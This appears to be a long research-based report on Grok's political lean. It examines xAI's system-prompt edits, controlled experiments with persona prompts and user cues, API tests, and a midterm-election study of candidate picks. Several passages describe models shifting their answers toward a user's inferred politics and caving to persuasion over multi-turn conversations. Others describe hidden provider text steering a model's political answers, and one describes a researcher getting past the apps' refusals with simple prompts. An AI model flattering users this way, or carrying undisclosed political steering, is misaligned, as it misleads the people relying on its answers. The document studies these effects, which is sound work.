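### Survey questions and ordinary conversation

A survey asks for a position on every question, but a chatbot in conversation can decline to take one. Timoneda, a political scientist at Purdue University, ran scripted conversations in which users revealed their politics in small talk, asked about abortion and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Grok 3 took a position in at most 8% of its replies to the initial question and to the first push. After the second push, it took a position with 56% of strongly liberal users and 68% of moderately liberal ones.

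The positions also depended heavily on who was asking. On a scale where 0 is the most anti-abortion answer and 10 the least, Grok 3 averaged 9.2 with strongly liberal users and 1.9 with moderately conservative ones. The New York Times's report that Grok's abortion answers moved left describes the option the model picks for an anonymous questioner who insists on a reply. A conservative user could have got no answer, or the opposite one, after chatting with Grok for a few minutes.

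These conversations took place months after the prompts were in use, and with different instructions, so they can't be used to correct the newspaper's figures. They suggest that an edit may change whether Grok answers at all, which a left-right score can miss. On political violence, the July prompt changed Grok's response from a refusal to a claim about the left. If the reporters scored refusals as neutral, that counts as a move to the right, although the model may have had the same leaning in May without expressing it.

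The wording of the questions also matters. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) tested the later Grok 4.3 with two sets of political prompts, one built from fixed templates and the other written by a language model. The templated prompts tended to get more polarised answers. A standard questionnaire might similarly make Grok look more partisan than it is in everyday use. Any such effect would alter the newspaper's scores for each version more than the change between versions, because the questions stayed the same.

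### Was the shift a correction?

Musk and xAI describe the edits as corrections. The company says it is committed to political neutrality, and Musk wrote in July that Grok was too "woke" and that he was working on it. When a test version of Grok 4.20 came out in 2026, he and X promoted it as the least "politically correct" chatbot, with less liberal bias than its rivals, according to Fox News.

The premise has some support, because Rozado found that Grok and other chatbots lean left. According to eWeek's summary, researchers told the New York Times that the causes include training data with a global perspective and training that rewards "kind and fair" answers. If a model leans left unintentionally, an instruction that moves it right could bring it closer to the middle. Hansen disagrees about the starting point, saying that Grok has always been further right than other chatbots, but it could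 still be left of the average American.

The newspaper's data can show which way Grok's answers moved and, subject to the reservations about the model, why. They can't show whether Grok ended up closer to neutral, because that depends on where neutral is. If 0 is neutral on a scale of political lean, the same three-point shift would bring Grok closer to neutral if it started at −4 and take it further away if it started at 0.

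However, the correction argument does not fit the social questions if The Decoder is right that Grok already leaned left on them and the newspaper is right that its answers then moved further left. In that case, the edits took Grok further from the centre on the subjects where Musk's complaint was most justified. On economic questions, the edits may have corrected Grok's answers, overcorrected them or done a bit of both, depending on where the answers began.

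The change in Grok's answer to the threat question suggests that the edit had an aim other than reaching the political middle. An edit with that aim should move answers towards what people on both sides find reasonable. This is only one answer, and many people share the concern about low fertility. But Musk had publicly objected to the old answer and promised to fix it, and the next day Grok gave an answer that Musk himself had given.

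*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) asked 7,434 participants to judge chatbots' answers and compared approval from liberals and conservatives. By that measure, every model leaned liberal by default except Grok, which leaned liberal on some issues and conservative on others.

That resembles the split the New York Times found a year earlier, although the study tested later models and can't show whether prompts or training caused the split. Brookings, a Washington think tank, gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and likewise found that Grok was the only one that had changed noticeably as politics in Washington shifted.

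Grok's answers on political violence can be checked against a factual record, so assessing them doesn't require deciding where the political center is. The Decoder notes that several studies support Grok's claim that right-wing violence has been deadlier. The July prompt moved Grok away from that evidence. A provider that wanted only to remove a political slant would have had no reason to change the June answer, which already warned about biased reporting and disputed definitions.

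## How far do prompts move political answers in controlled experiments?

In most of the Grok episodes, something besides the prompt may have changed, such as the model version, the search results or the threads that users brought to the bot. Controlled experiments remove most of that doubt, because researchers keep the model's weights fixed, change one piece of text, ask the same questions many times and compare the answers. These experiments are less realistic, however, because most use questionnaires and accept only short, fixed answers.

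Some experiments put the political cue in the system prompt, as a provider would, while others put it in the user's message. Results from one setup may not hold for the other.

### The questionnaires

The Political Compass Test, which Rozado gave to Grok in 2023, asks respondents whether they agree or disagree with 62 statements. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) counts 36 of the statements as right-wing and 20 as left-wing, so a model that tends to agree with everything scores slightly right of centre.

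The Pew items are survey questions from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation whose data show how Democrats and Republicans answered each one. A tester can check which party's supporters a model's answers resemble, but only for American parties. Törnberg and Schimmel's comparison data date from 2017 to 2021.

Both instruments force a choice, and *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) found that scores depend on how the tester words the request. As with the New York Times's questions, these flaws weaken claims about a model's political position more than they weaken comparisons between two prompts.

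### Personas in the system prompt

In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of system prompts, which a provider controls. They wrote 12 prompts of 70 to 250 words, each describing a political persona in the second person ("You believe..."). Three pushed left on economics, three pushed right, three pushed towards social liberty and three towards social authority. Each group ranged from moderate to extreme. Seven commercial models, including Grok 4.3, answered 70 questions ten times under each persona and ten times without one, producing 63,700 answers.

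The choice of persona accounted for about 88% of the variance in economic scores and 93% in social scores, while the choice of model accounted for under 3% of either. Under the most authoritarian persona, the models' average score fell from about 56 to about 6 on a scale from authority (0) to liberty (100). A politically neutral persona of similar length moved DeepSeek's scores by only 4 points, compared with 38 for the extreme political ones, so the shift came from the prompts' content rather than their length.

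Timoneda's summary is that the persona, not the model, determines the answer. That is fair for personas this forceful, but the percentages depend on the design, since prompts that range from a revolutionary socialist to a hardline authoritarian are bound to spread the scores widely. Bućan and colleagues cite an audit by Sakhawat and colleagues that kept the persona fixed and varied the wording of the questionnaire. In that audit, the choice of model accounted for more than 90% of the variance. In the persona experiment, the low figure for models is more informative than the high one for personas, because a model that ignored its instructions would have raised the figure for models.

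In a follow-up test, the researchers asked for two positions at once. All seven models came closer to the familiar combinations (left-wing and progressive, right-wing and traditional) than to left-wing traditionalism or free-market progressivism. Personas that named only an economic position and a view of government also moved answers about social tradition, and the authoritarian right-wing persona made every model more traditional. Based on that pattern, pushing a model to the right on economics should also move its social answers to the right, which makes the leftward shift that the New York Times found on social issues harder to explain.

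In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) used far more personas and much milder ones. Seven open-weight models (which anyone can download) took the Political Compass Test as each of 200,000 invented people, such as a French filmmaker or a Sri Lankan athletics coach. The study measures the effect of persona text but doesn't test whether it works better in a system prompt or a user's message.

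Most answers stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the political compass, whichever person the model was imitating. Larger models ranged more widely. Those with 7 to 8 billion parameters covered 14% to 35% of the compass, while those with 70 billion or more covered 37% to 49%.

The researchers then added an explicit label to every persona. The label "right-authoritarian" moved all seven models in the intended direction. On a scale from −10 to 10, it moved Llama 3.1 70B 4.7 points right on economics and 7.2 points towards authority. "Left-libertarian" moved the same model 1.0 points left and 1.9 points towards liberty.

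For the large models, these effects are much larger than the shifts caused by rewording the request, which moved Llama 3.1 70B's average by about half a point. This isn't true of some small models, such as Mistral 7B, which moved 1.25 points on the social axis with the left-libertarian label and about 1.5 with rewording alone.

### When system prompts did little

Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026), in *Political Plasticity*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about system prompts. They tested models on 200 yes-or-no questions, using the system prompt to tell each model to answer from a left-wing or right-wing position. Most models' answers barely changed. A second version of the prompt, which spelled out positions on nine topics, including immigration and gun control, had little more effect. The answers shifted much more, mainly on economics, when the researchers instead put four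 political questions with left-wing or right-wing answers in the user's message.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of models. Most of Bianchi and colleagues' models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, among the newest, did follow the system prompt. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) likewise found that small models treated short and detailed personas alike, while larger ones used the extra detail. But size can't fully explain the disagreement, because GPT-4.1's answers also moved little and those of the small Gemma 2 2B moved a lot.

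The comparison between the two positions is also confounded, because the system prompts described an ideology while the user messages contained worked examples. The result therefore doesn't show that models give more weight to users than to providers. When the researchers reversed the questions, so that "yes" became the conservative answer, most of the models moved in the wrong direction, which suggests that they were partly reacting to the format and not only to the political content.

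### A line from xAI's own files

xAI's edits gave general advice about scepticism and the media, which is not much like a hardline persona or a bare label. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested a much closer match, the published template behind the button on X that explains a post. One of its four guidelines for Grok asks for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives", and none mentions abortion.

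The researchers had Grok 4.1 Fast explain 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts five times each, with three claims per explanation. Of its claims about the pro-choice posts, 35% supported the post and 10% opposed it. Most of its claims about the pro-life posts supported the post, and 4% opposed it. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated the gap in support at 24 percentage points.

They then reran the test four times, leaving out a different guideline each time. The line about mainstream narratives accounted for about 20 of the 24 points. Without it, the remaining lean was small enough to be chance. xAI says it ran this kind of ablation in July 2025, but it did not publish its numbers, as the researchers did.

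The experiment covers one subject and 78 posts, and it used another language model to judge the claims. Even so, it is the best evidence that a general line about scepticism, as xAI worded it, can move Grok's answers on a specific issue to the right. Such a line may not always have that effect, since answers about abortion moved left in the New York Times test, which used different prompts and a different task.

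The same study also tested whether an instruction can stop models from changing the political opinions in a text. The researchers gave nine other models social media posts to improve and told them, in the system prompt, to preserve the author's meaning. All nine still shifted the opinions in the posts. Gemma 3 12B, for example, made posts more favourable to every topic tested except atheism. When the researchers added conservative viewpoints to the system prompt, the tilt in favour of abortion weakened and then reversed.

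### One sentence about the user

Törnberg and Schimmel left the system prompt empty and changed only what the user said. Six models answered political questions either with no introduction or after a sentence such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." The whole experiment produced 30,990 responses.

The main comparison used the 500 Pew items on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. The table shows the share of these items on which a model's answer was closer to the Democrats'.

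| What the user said | Share closer to Democrats, across the six models |
|---|---|
| No introduction | 70–77% |
| "As a progressive Democrat..." | 85–93% |
| "As a conservative Republican..." | 14–43% |

The conservative sentence cut the share by 28 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model, while the progressive one raised it by 10 to 17. When the user claimed to be a university researcher, the share changed by no more than 5 points. On the Political Compass Test, the conservative sentence moved every model except GPT-4o, five of the six, from left of centre to right of centre.

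People rarely announce their party before asking a question, but they do choose their words. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, tested subtler signals, again from the user's side. Ten models answered questions about ten political topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. The researchers varied three things:

- the terms in the question, such as "undocumented migrants" or "illegal immigrants";
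- the premise, for example that immigration strains public services or that it helps the economy grow;
- a short biography of the user.

Opposing terms moved answers apart by an average of 0.74 points on a five-point scale, and opposing premises by 1.14. Changing the terms reversed the side a model took in 16.9% of matched pairs for the seven open-weight models and 4.2% for the three commercial ones. Among the commercial models, GPT-6 Luna switched sides in 20.9% of pairs on multiple-choice questions, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in at most 0.9%.

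The premise result doesn't necessarily show that a model's position on immigration policy changed, because agreeing that immigration strains services is compatible with agreeing that it helps growth. Varying the terms is a cleaner test, though "illegal" also implies a judgment.

Stated ideology mattered far more than anything else in the biographies. Answers to liberal and conservative users differed by 0.6 to 1.5 points, depending on the model. Race, gender, age and education had little effect. The researchers dropped Gemini from this comparison because it gave usable answers to only 59% of the prompts, and it failed more often with conservative users than with liberal ones.

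### Answers that stay put

Some of a model's answers don't change at all, which an average doesn't show. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) asked nine models about 24 issues, mostly international disputes. After asking each question directly, they tried four ways to shift the answer: an argument for the other side, arguments for both sides, a reversed question, and a translation into a language of the region. All of these prompts were in the user's message. In 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue, none of the four methods changed the answer.

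GPT-5's answers show how much depends on the issue.

| Question | GPT-5's direct answer | Methods that changed it | Models (of nine) that changed at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did demands for democracy trigger the Arab Spring? | Yes | 2 of 4 | 8 |
| Which side is justified over Kashmir? | India | 1 of 4 | 8 |
| Is China violating human rights in Xinjiang? | Yes | 0 of 4 | 2 |
| Was the 2017 blockade of Qatar justified? | No | 0 of 4 | 0 |

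On the Arab Spring, GPT-5 first answered that democratic aspirations were "the primary driver". When the prompt included a brief counterargument, it answered that democracy was "not the main motivation" and pointed to corruption, unemployment and police brutality. Historians could defend either answer, and the first already mentioned economic grievances, so a small change of emphasis was enough to change the answer from yes to no. The question about Xinjiang leaves less room for this kind of shift.

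How well the facts are documented doesn't fully explain which answers resist change, though. When asked about Xinjiang, DeepSeek's model initially denied any violations, while the other eight models took the opposite position. It repeated the denial after a counterargument, although two of the four methods changed its majority answer. DeepSeek is a Chinese company, and the model's training or filtering most likely explains the denial.

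Grok-3-mini was the most consistent of the nine models. Its answer changed on only five issues, compared with 19 for Mistral 7B, and an opposing argument changed it just once. This is weak evidence of how it would respond to xAI, because a model can resist a user's arguments and still follow its provider's instructions. In Bućan and colleagues' experiment, system prompts readily shifted the political positions of a later and larger Grok model. When the researchers asked for an economic and a social position together, its answers covered a wider range of positions than any other model's.

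Alali and colleagues used arguments roughly one sentence long and did not try role-play or longer conversations. They therefore describe their results on persistence as lower bounds, though stronger pressure would presumably produce more changes and so less persistence. Some of the changes they recorded may be noise, because every model reversed itself at least once when they only paraphrased a direct question.

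Explicit personas also fail to change some answers. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, models given an "authoritarian-left" persona still gave libertarian answers to some social questions. A prompt's effect can also depend on language. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), prompts that favoured government power or individual rights had little effect on Claude Sonnet 4 in English but a much larger effect in Romanian and Chinese. Gemma 3 27B's answers shifted in all three languages.

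### Why right-wing cues usually move models further

By Törnberg and Schimmel's main measure, the conservative sentence had eight times the effect of the progressive one. Much of this difference comes from where the models started. If a model already sides with Democrats on 75% of items, a progressive sentence can add at most 25 points, while a conservative one can take away 75. The effects are much closer when measured as a share of the largest possible shift, at roughly 40% to 70% for the progressive sentence and 40% to 80% for the conservative one.

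Bućan and colleagues found the same thing with system prompts. The most extreme right-wing economic persona moved models by 52 points on average, and the most extreme left-wing one by 38. Six of the seven models started on the left, so they had further to move to the right. But they ended up slightly closer to the left-wing target (8 points away) than to the right-wing one (11 points), so reporting only the distance moved could wrongly suggest that models follow right-wing instructions more closely.

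Starting points don't explain every case. Under the label "left-libertarian", three of the four small models tested by Bernardelle and colleagues moved right on economics, while the larger models did not. Qwen 2.5 7B moved 2.8 points right, further than under "right-authoritarian". Perhaps the small models responded more to "libertarian", which in American usage often means support for free markets, than to "left".

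Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found an asymmetry in the other direction. Compared with neutral survey questions, terms and premises from the side that liberal biographies favoured moved answers by 0.74 points, and those from the other side moved them by only 0.23. Models that lean left should have had less room to move that way, so the kind of cue must matter too. An identity can imply a whole set of answers, whereas a loaded premise is only a claim that the model can accept or reject.

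A stronger prompt doesn't always move a model further. In Bućan and colleagues' test, five of the seven models scored less left-wing on economics under the most extreme left-wing persona than under the middle one. Neutral answers fell from 38% without a persona to 2% under the extreme one, so they don't explain the result. The researchers suggest that training may limit extreme answers, or that the models had nearly reached the end of their range, but they can't tell which.

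### Three explanations of why prompts work

One explanation is that a model learns many viewpoints from its huge body of training text, and the prompt selects among them. This would explain why larger models had a wider range and why all models had trouble with unusual combinations, since left-wing traditionalists presumably write less online than left-wing progressives do. It also fits the results of *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, in which Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) changed models' political answers in several languages by adjusting the models' internal activity directly, without any political prompt. This suggests that the models had already learned those viewpoints.

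A second explanation is that the prompt makes the model play a part. Bućan and colleagues wrote their personas to produce this effect, and a model that answers as a revolutionary socialist on request can evidently imitate one. The imitation could be very consistent on a questionnaire and still disappear in a different task, such as summarising a news story.

Törnberg and Schimmel favour a third explanation, accommodation, in which the model adjusts its answer to what the listener seems to want. They asked the models which answer the questioner wanted to hear. When the questioner gave no introduction, the models picked the Democrats' preferred answer 75% of the time. This rose to 87% for a progressive user and fell to 19% for a conservative one. In a separate test, the models described the unnamed questioner as a researcher, pollster or academic 94% of the time. The left-wing lean in ordinary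 tests may therefore partly be an adjustment to an imagined academic.

They also point out that the models furthest to the left at the start moved furthest to the right (a correlation of 0.80). In their view, a model that was merely following instructions would have resisted more if it was more committed to the left. The small sample of six models weakens this argument, and following instructions could also produce the same pattern. If the conservative sentence worked as an order to answer like a Republican, all six models would end up in roughly the same place, so the ones that started furthest left would move furthest.

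The models' answers about what the user wanted to hear are better evidence, but Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge that they don't show the models use such guesses when nobody asks for them. *Framing the Narrative* provides a little evidence that they do. Its biographies describe the user and can't easily be read as orders to the model, yet stated ideology still shifted the answers. However, a model that was constantly guessing at the user's politics should also have reacted to race, age and education, which predict voting, and these had little effect.

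All three explanations could be partly right, and their relative importance may differ between system prompts and user messages. Accommodation is a poor explanation for Bućan and colleagues' results, because a persona in the system prompt describes the model and needn't reveal anything about the listener, but it explains Törnberg and Schimmel's results much better. Experiments that vary the model's persona and the user's identity separately would help distinguish the explanations.

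| Test | Selecting a viewpoint | Playing a part | Accommodation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system prompt gives the model a conservative persona, and the user is a liberal | A mixture, depending on which text is stronger | Conservative answers | Liberal answers |
| The conservative text is in a quoted article that describes neither the model nor the user | Answers move right | Little change | Little change |
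| The user asks the model to drop the persona and answer again | Some of the shift remains | The shift disappears | Answers follow the user |

The second test would be particularly useful for the @grok bot, which reads other people's posts before it answers.

### Prompts compared with fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also change a model's politics, as Rozado showed, and can do so by accident. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* found that fine-tuning models on everyday tasks, such as summarising and answering questions, significantly changed their political scores, even with a method that alters very few of the weights. Prompt wording also had a significant effect and interacted with fine-tuning, so the same change of wording can have different effects before and after fine-tuning.

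Fine-tuning a model on one political topic can change its answers on others. In *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025), training a model on right-leaning text about race also moved its answers about the economy. The researchers identified the parts of the network that seemed to carry general political leanings and froze them during training, but this reduced the spread to other topics by only 20%. Bućan and colleagues' system prompts also moved answers on subjects the prompts didn't mention, so such spread is not a reliable sign that someone has changed the model's weights.

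A political lean in a model's weights is also hard to remove completely. *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026) found a direction in a model's internal activity that tracked partisanship, then cancelled out that direction. The model's text about Bernie Sanders and the minimum wage became neutral, but its text about repealing Obamacare still leaned left. One possible reason is that the lean is spread throughout the weights.

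No experiment yet seems to have directly compared system prompts with fine-tuning by using each to give the same model the same political position, then measuring how far the model moves and how well the position holds up under argument. Bućan and colleagues expect that a provider can move a model's starting point with a prompt, but would have to retrain the model or change its internal activity to reach positions a prompt can't.

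### Long conversations and counterarguments

Nearly all of these results come from exchanges of one question and one answer. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) followed 300 five-turn conversations in which another language model played the user. The model under test kept the same verdict throughout in only 31.5% of them. In 44% of the conversations where the simulated user took a side, the model's verdict differed from the user's at the start and matched it at the end.

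*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) found much more stability. The study took eight models through 20 four-stage role-plays about subjects such as joining a union or a city's immigration policy. No model's overall lean moved by more than 8.5 points on a 200-point scale, although the models took firmer positions as the stories went on. The two results are compatible because the simulated users argued for a particular answer, while the role-plays pressed a model to decide without consistently pushing it to one side.

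Both studies tested models' default positions. A position that comes from a system prompt could be weaker, because the prompt is a few lines of text that make up less of the context as a conversation grows. It could also be stronger, because those lines stay in the context at every turn and post-training teaches models to follow them.

The nearest evidence concerns personality. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites work by Li and colleagues in which Llama 2 70B, now an old model, drifted significantly from its assigned personality within eight rounds of conversation with itself. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked the internal activity of three newer models and found that they drifted from their usual assistant character most often in conversations about philosophy and therapy, and hardly at all in coding. A long political argument is probably more like philosophy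 than coding, so a prompted stance may well fade during one, but none of these studies tested that directly.

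## How does Grok lean when its public chat prompt is removed?

Calling Grok through the API leaves out the instructions that xAI writes for its public products, leaving only the model's weights, any text the API adds by itself, and web search if the tester turns it on. Such a test should come closer to Grok's default lean than anything people see on X, but the results at first seem contradictory. In June 2026, Grok 4.3 gave left-leaning arguments more often than right-leaning ones. In October, Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of the answers in which it picked a major-party candidate.

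### Text that the API adds

An API test still doesn't measure the default lean exactly. What it measures is closer to

lean(xAI's added text + tester's prompt + search results; weights)

xAI does add text. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), a summary of how the company built and tested that model, describes a fixed prefix in the API's system prompt that reminds the model of xAI's safety policy. The added text may cover politics too. Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, a catalogue entry for the company's cloud customers, lists "system prompt injections for honesty and political objectivity" among the methods behind the model's alignment. A customer who wrote no instructions at all could therefore still get a model with instructions about politics.

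### xAI's own test of Grok 4

xAI published a political score for Grok 4 in August 2025, six weeks after the launch. For xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), the company measured "soft bias", which means framing the facts more favourably for one side than for the other. The test consists of mirrored questions. One asks "Are conservatives more violent than liberals", for example, and its partner swaps the two groups. Another language model then compares the two answers for differences in tone, such as forcefulness, hedging and moral language. It gives each pair 0 for no bias, 0.5 for some or 1 for significant bias.

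Grok 4 averaged 0.36 through the API, which means at least a third of the pairs showed a difference in tone. The average could come from significant bias in 36% of the pairs, some bias in 72%, or a mixture. The score doesn't show which way Grok leans, because a model that is harsher on conservatives gets the same score as one that is harsher on liberals by the same amount. xAI also didn't publish the questions.

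xAI's main safeguard was a set of explicit instructions in the system prompt to avoid this and other unwanted behaviour. The company reports that adding them "sharply reduces" political bias, but it gives only one figure, presumably the one with the instructions in place. Outsiders therefore can't work out the size of the reduction.

The safeguard also makes the New York Times's comparison with "Unprompted Grok" harder to interpret. If the reporters tested Grok 4 after xAI added these instructions to the API, some of the neutrality they found may have come from text they couldn't see.

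### Anthropic's mirrored requests

Grok 4 did much better on another test with mirrored prompts. Anthropic wrote 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics for *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). Each pair asks for help with the same subject from opposite political sides, and the tasks include persuasive essays, stories, jokes and analyses of evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether a model had given both sides similar depth, engagement and evidence.

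Grok 4 scored 96% for even-handedness, compared with 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4 Maverick.

Anthropic tested Grok 4 "with its system prompt", so the result doesn't show how Grok leans without one. Anthropic says it included system prompts where they were public, so it presumably used xAI's published chat prompt. The July version of that prompt let Grok ignore a user's demand for a partisan answer, which might well have raised Grok's score. GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt, and the Claude models had one that asked for even-handedness, so the models were ranked under different set-ups. Anthropic warns that system prompts can appreciably change the results.

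Anthropic competes with xAI, chose criteria that match what it trains Claude to do, and used its own model as the grader. But self-interest doesn't explain Grok's result, because Grok scored slightly higher than both Claude models. When Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample of the same answers, GPT-5's grades for even-handedness matched Claude's 92% of the time. Anthropic also released the questions and grading instructions, so anyone can check the figures.

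Grok may still have a political preference despite its 96% score. A model that writes equally good essays for and against gun control will score very well, whichever side it takes when asked for its own view. Only 34% of Grok's answers acknowledged opposing views. Most of the time it argued the side the user requested, and it did so about equally well for both sides.

This also explains how the same model could average 0.36 on xAI's test. A question about which group is more violent has a factually correct side, while a request for an essay does not. A model that answers truthfully will say yes to one version of the question and no to the other, and its tone may change with the answer. That could account for some of the "bias" in xAI's score, although the judge was supposed to grade only tone. The two companies also used different prompts and graders.

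### The Washington Post's 30-word answers

Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, reports a Washington Post test that left out xAI's chat prompt. Through their APIs, six models answered policy questions from Dartmouth and Stanford researchers on subjects such as the death penalty, taxes on the wealthy and the electoral college. The newspaper's own system prompt limited answers to 30 words, asked for simple language and ruled out the first person, but contained nothing about politics. The article doesn't mention web search, so Grok's answers probably came from its weights and whatever xAI's API added.

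A reporter read each answer and recorded whether it contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, the shares with only left-leaning arguments were:

- GPT-5.5: 80%
- DeepSeek V4 Pro: 70%
- Arya, from the right-wing social network Gab: 50%
- Claude Opus 4.8: 43%
- Grok 4.3: 40%
- Gemini 3.1 Pro: 7%

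These percentages fit a set of 30 questions, which would mean Grok gave 12 purely left-leaning answers. It gave fewer purely right-leaning answers, but still more than any other model did. So Grok 4.3 leaned left on this test, though less than most of the other models.

The newspaper also asked every question five times and used a second language model to sort the answers. The model's labels matched the reporter's in 98% of cases, and the shares stayed fairly stable, so chance is unlikely to explain the main result.

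The 30-word limit is a bigger concern, because it leaves little room to argue both sides of the death penalty. A model that would normally give its preferred argument first and the objection second may have to drop the objection. Anthropic made a similar complaint about how the test treated Claude. But the limit can't fully explain one-sided answers, because Gemini fitted both sides into 93% of its answers.

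Some of the questions also don't fit the left and right labels well. One was whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources, and only Gemini gave an argument in favour. If the reporter coded opposition to conquest as left-leaning, Grok's left-wing total included a position that most American conservatives would probably share.

Grok's answer on trans rights was purely right-leaning. The Decoder notes that this matches Musk's public position and suspects that someone deliberately intervened on the subject. Grok also gave a conservative answer about gender in July 2025, but the public bot's prompt was in place then. The newspaper's test didn't use that prompt, so the later answer must have come from the weights or from xAI's added text. xAI may have deliberately trained Grok on the subject, or a large share of posts from X in the training data might have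 had the same effect without anyone singling it out. One topic is too little evidence to tell which.

### Nearly 500 elections

Before the November 2026 midterm elections, Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in a particular race. The researchers named the race but not the candidates, and told the models to pick one candidate without hedging. They used the APIs, turned on each company's web search and wrote no system prompt.

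*AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese report based on Convovo's published data, gives the full counts. The main sample had 479 races for Congress and state governor. The researchers asked each model about each race three times, for a total of 1,437 answers per model.

| | Grok 4.7 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 375 | 313 |
| Named a Republican or a Democrat | 1,038 | 1,111 |
| Of these, Republican | 952 (92%) | 29 (3%) |
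| Of these, Democrat | 86 (8%) | 1,082 (97%) |

The well-known percentages leave out refusals and the few answers that named other candidates. When these are included, Grok named a Republican in 66% of its answers and GPT named a Democrat in 75%. Both leans are still very large, and the two models agreed in fewer than a tenth of the races.

Both models often picked against the district's dominant party. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch article on the study, reports that GPT chose the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts and Grok chose the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones. Parikh told TechCrunch that Grok was more likely to suggest the Democrat when the Republican was caught up in a controversy, such as claims of sexual harassment.

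Both companies' consumer apps refused to answer the same question. OpenAI said the study therefore didn't reflect what people experience in ChatGPT. That's a fair point about normal use, but Parikh later got past the refusals with simple prompts, and the apps' recommendations largely matched those from the API. The apps may have the same lean even though they normally refuse to answer, but the published accounts give no numbers for this follow-up.

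### How search could create the lean

Grok's Republican picks largely depended on web search. At TechCrunch's request, Parikh repeated the test on 30 races with search switched off and the candidates' names in the question. GPT chose the Democrat in 24 races and the Republican in one, and refused in five. Grok refused in 27 races and chose the Democrat in the other three.

Antipov (2026), in *Grok за республиканцев, GPT за демократов*, cautions that 30 races are too few to establish the cause. Convovo also ran this version on all 479 races, and Grok still declined all three times in 441 of them (92%), compared with 43 for GPT.

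Parikh concluded that GPT "has mostly decided already", because its preference is in the weights, while for Grok "it really is the search pattern" that determines the answer. The evidence on GPT is good, since its lean persisted without any sources. The conclusion about Grok is less certain, because this version of the test both switched off search and supplied names and parties. Convovo also ran a version without search that kept the original question, and comparing it with the main test would show the effect of search alone.

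Grok's refusals aren't evidence of neutrality, because it may have lacked information about the candidates. Most candidates for the House of Representatives are little known, and many entered their races after the models' training data ended, so a model that can't look them up has little basis for recommending one. GPT may have chosen by party label. Grok's three picks were all Democrats, which hints at a left-leaning default, but three coin tosses would give the same result one time in eight.

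Even if search did produce the Republican picks, the weights could still be responsible, because the model decides what to look for. The process has three steps:

1. The model writes search queries.
2. The search tool finds and ranks pages.
3. The model reads some of them and chooses a candidate.

Convovo found differences at the first two steps. Grok searched more often for immigration, taxes, crime and energy, while GPT searched more often for healthcare and abortion. Grok usually looked up both candidates, but GPT sometimes searched only for the Democrat. Grok's results included X in 41% of answers, a conservative Christian voter guide in 39% and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. Its results also included nonpartisan sites such as Ballotpedia. GPT relied heavily on Wikipedia, the Associated Press, Axios and Reddit.

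Grok's queries could reflect a preference in its weights, and the search results could reflect how xAI's search tool ranks pages. Parikh suspects that both models were searching for reasons to justify leans they already had. That doesn't fit Grok very well, because if it already had a firm preference for Republicans, it would probably have picked at least a few of them without search, as GPT did with Democrats. A mild preference that appears only when Grok has material to cite would fit its results both with and without search.

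Grok doesn't always rely on conservative sources for political questions. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI’s election news diet*, asked five models a simple open-ended question about each of the 35 Senate races on each of the last 18 days of the campaign. Grok searched for the candidates, the issues and how to vote, and it drew on the New York Times, the sort of source Musk has attacked for years, more than any other news outlet.

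The two studies can both be right. X and a voter guide aren't news outlets, so they could appear often in Grok's searches while the New York Times still led among newspapers. The wording of the question probably mattered too, because pages that recommend candidates are the most useful when a user demands a name, and advocacy groups publish many of those pages. But the wording can't be the full explanation, because GPT received the same demand and ended up with Wikipedia and the Associated Press.

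A cleaner experiment would save the pages that each model found and swap them. If Grok chose Democrats after reading GPT's pages, its lean would come from its sources, whereas if it still chose Republicans, the cause would be how it reads them. No one seems to have published such a test, though saved pages would make one fairly easy to run.

### The 1,240 unseen tokens

Every request that Convovo sent to Grok carried about 1,240 tokens (roughly 900 English words) of extra input that the researchers hadn't written and couldn't view or remove. Parikh said it might be "hidden instructions". In *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів*, a Ukrainian version of the TechCrunch article, Сизов (2026) adds that Parikh thought Grok's reasoning read as though Grok had been told that certain positions were desirable. Parikh didn't know where this came from. xAI didn't reply to TechCrunch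 in time.

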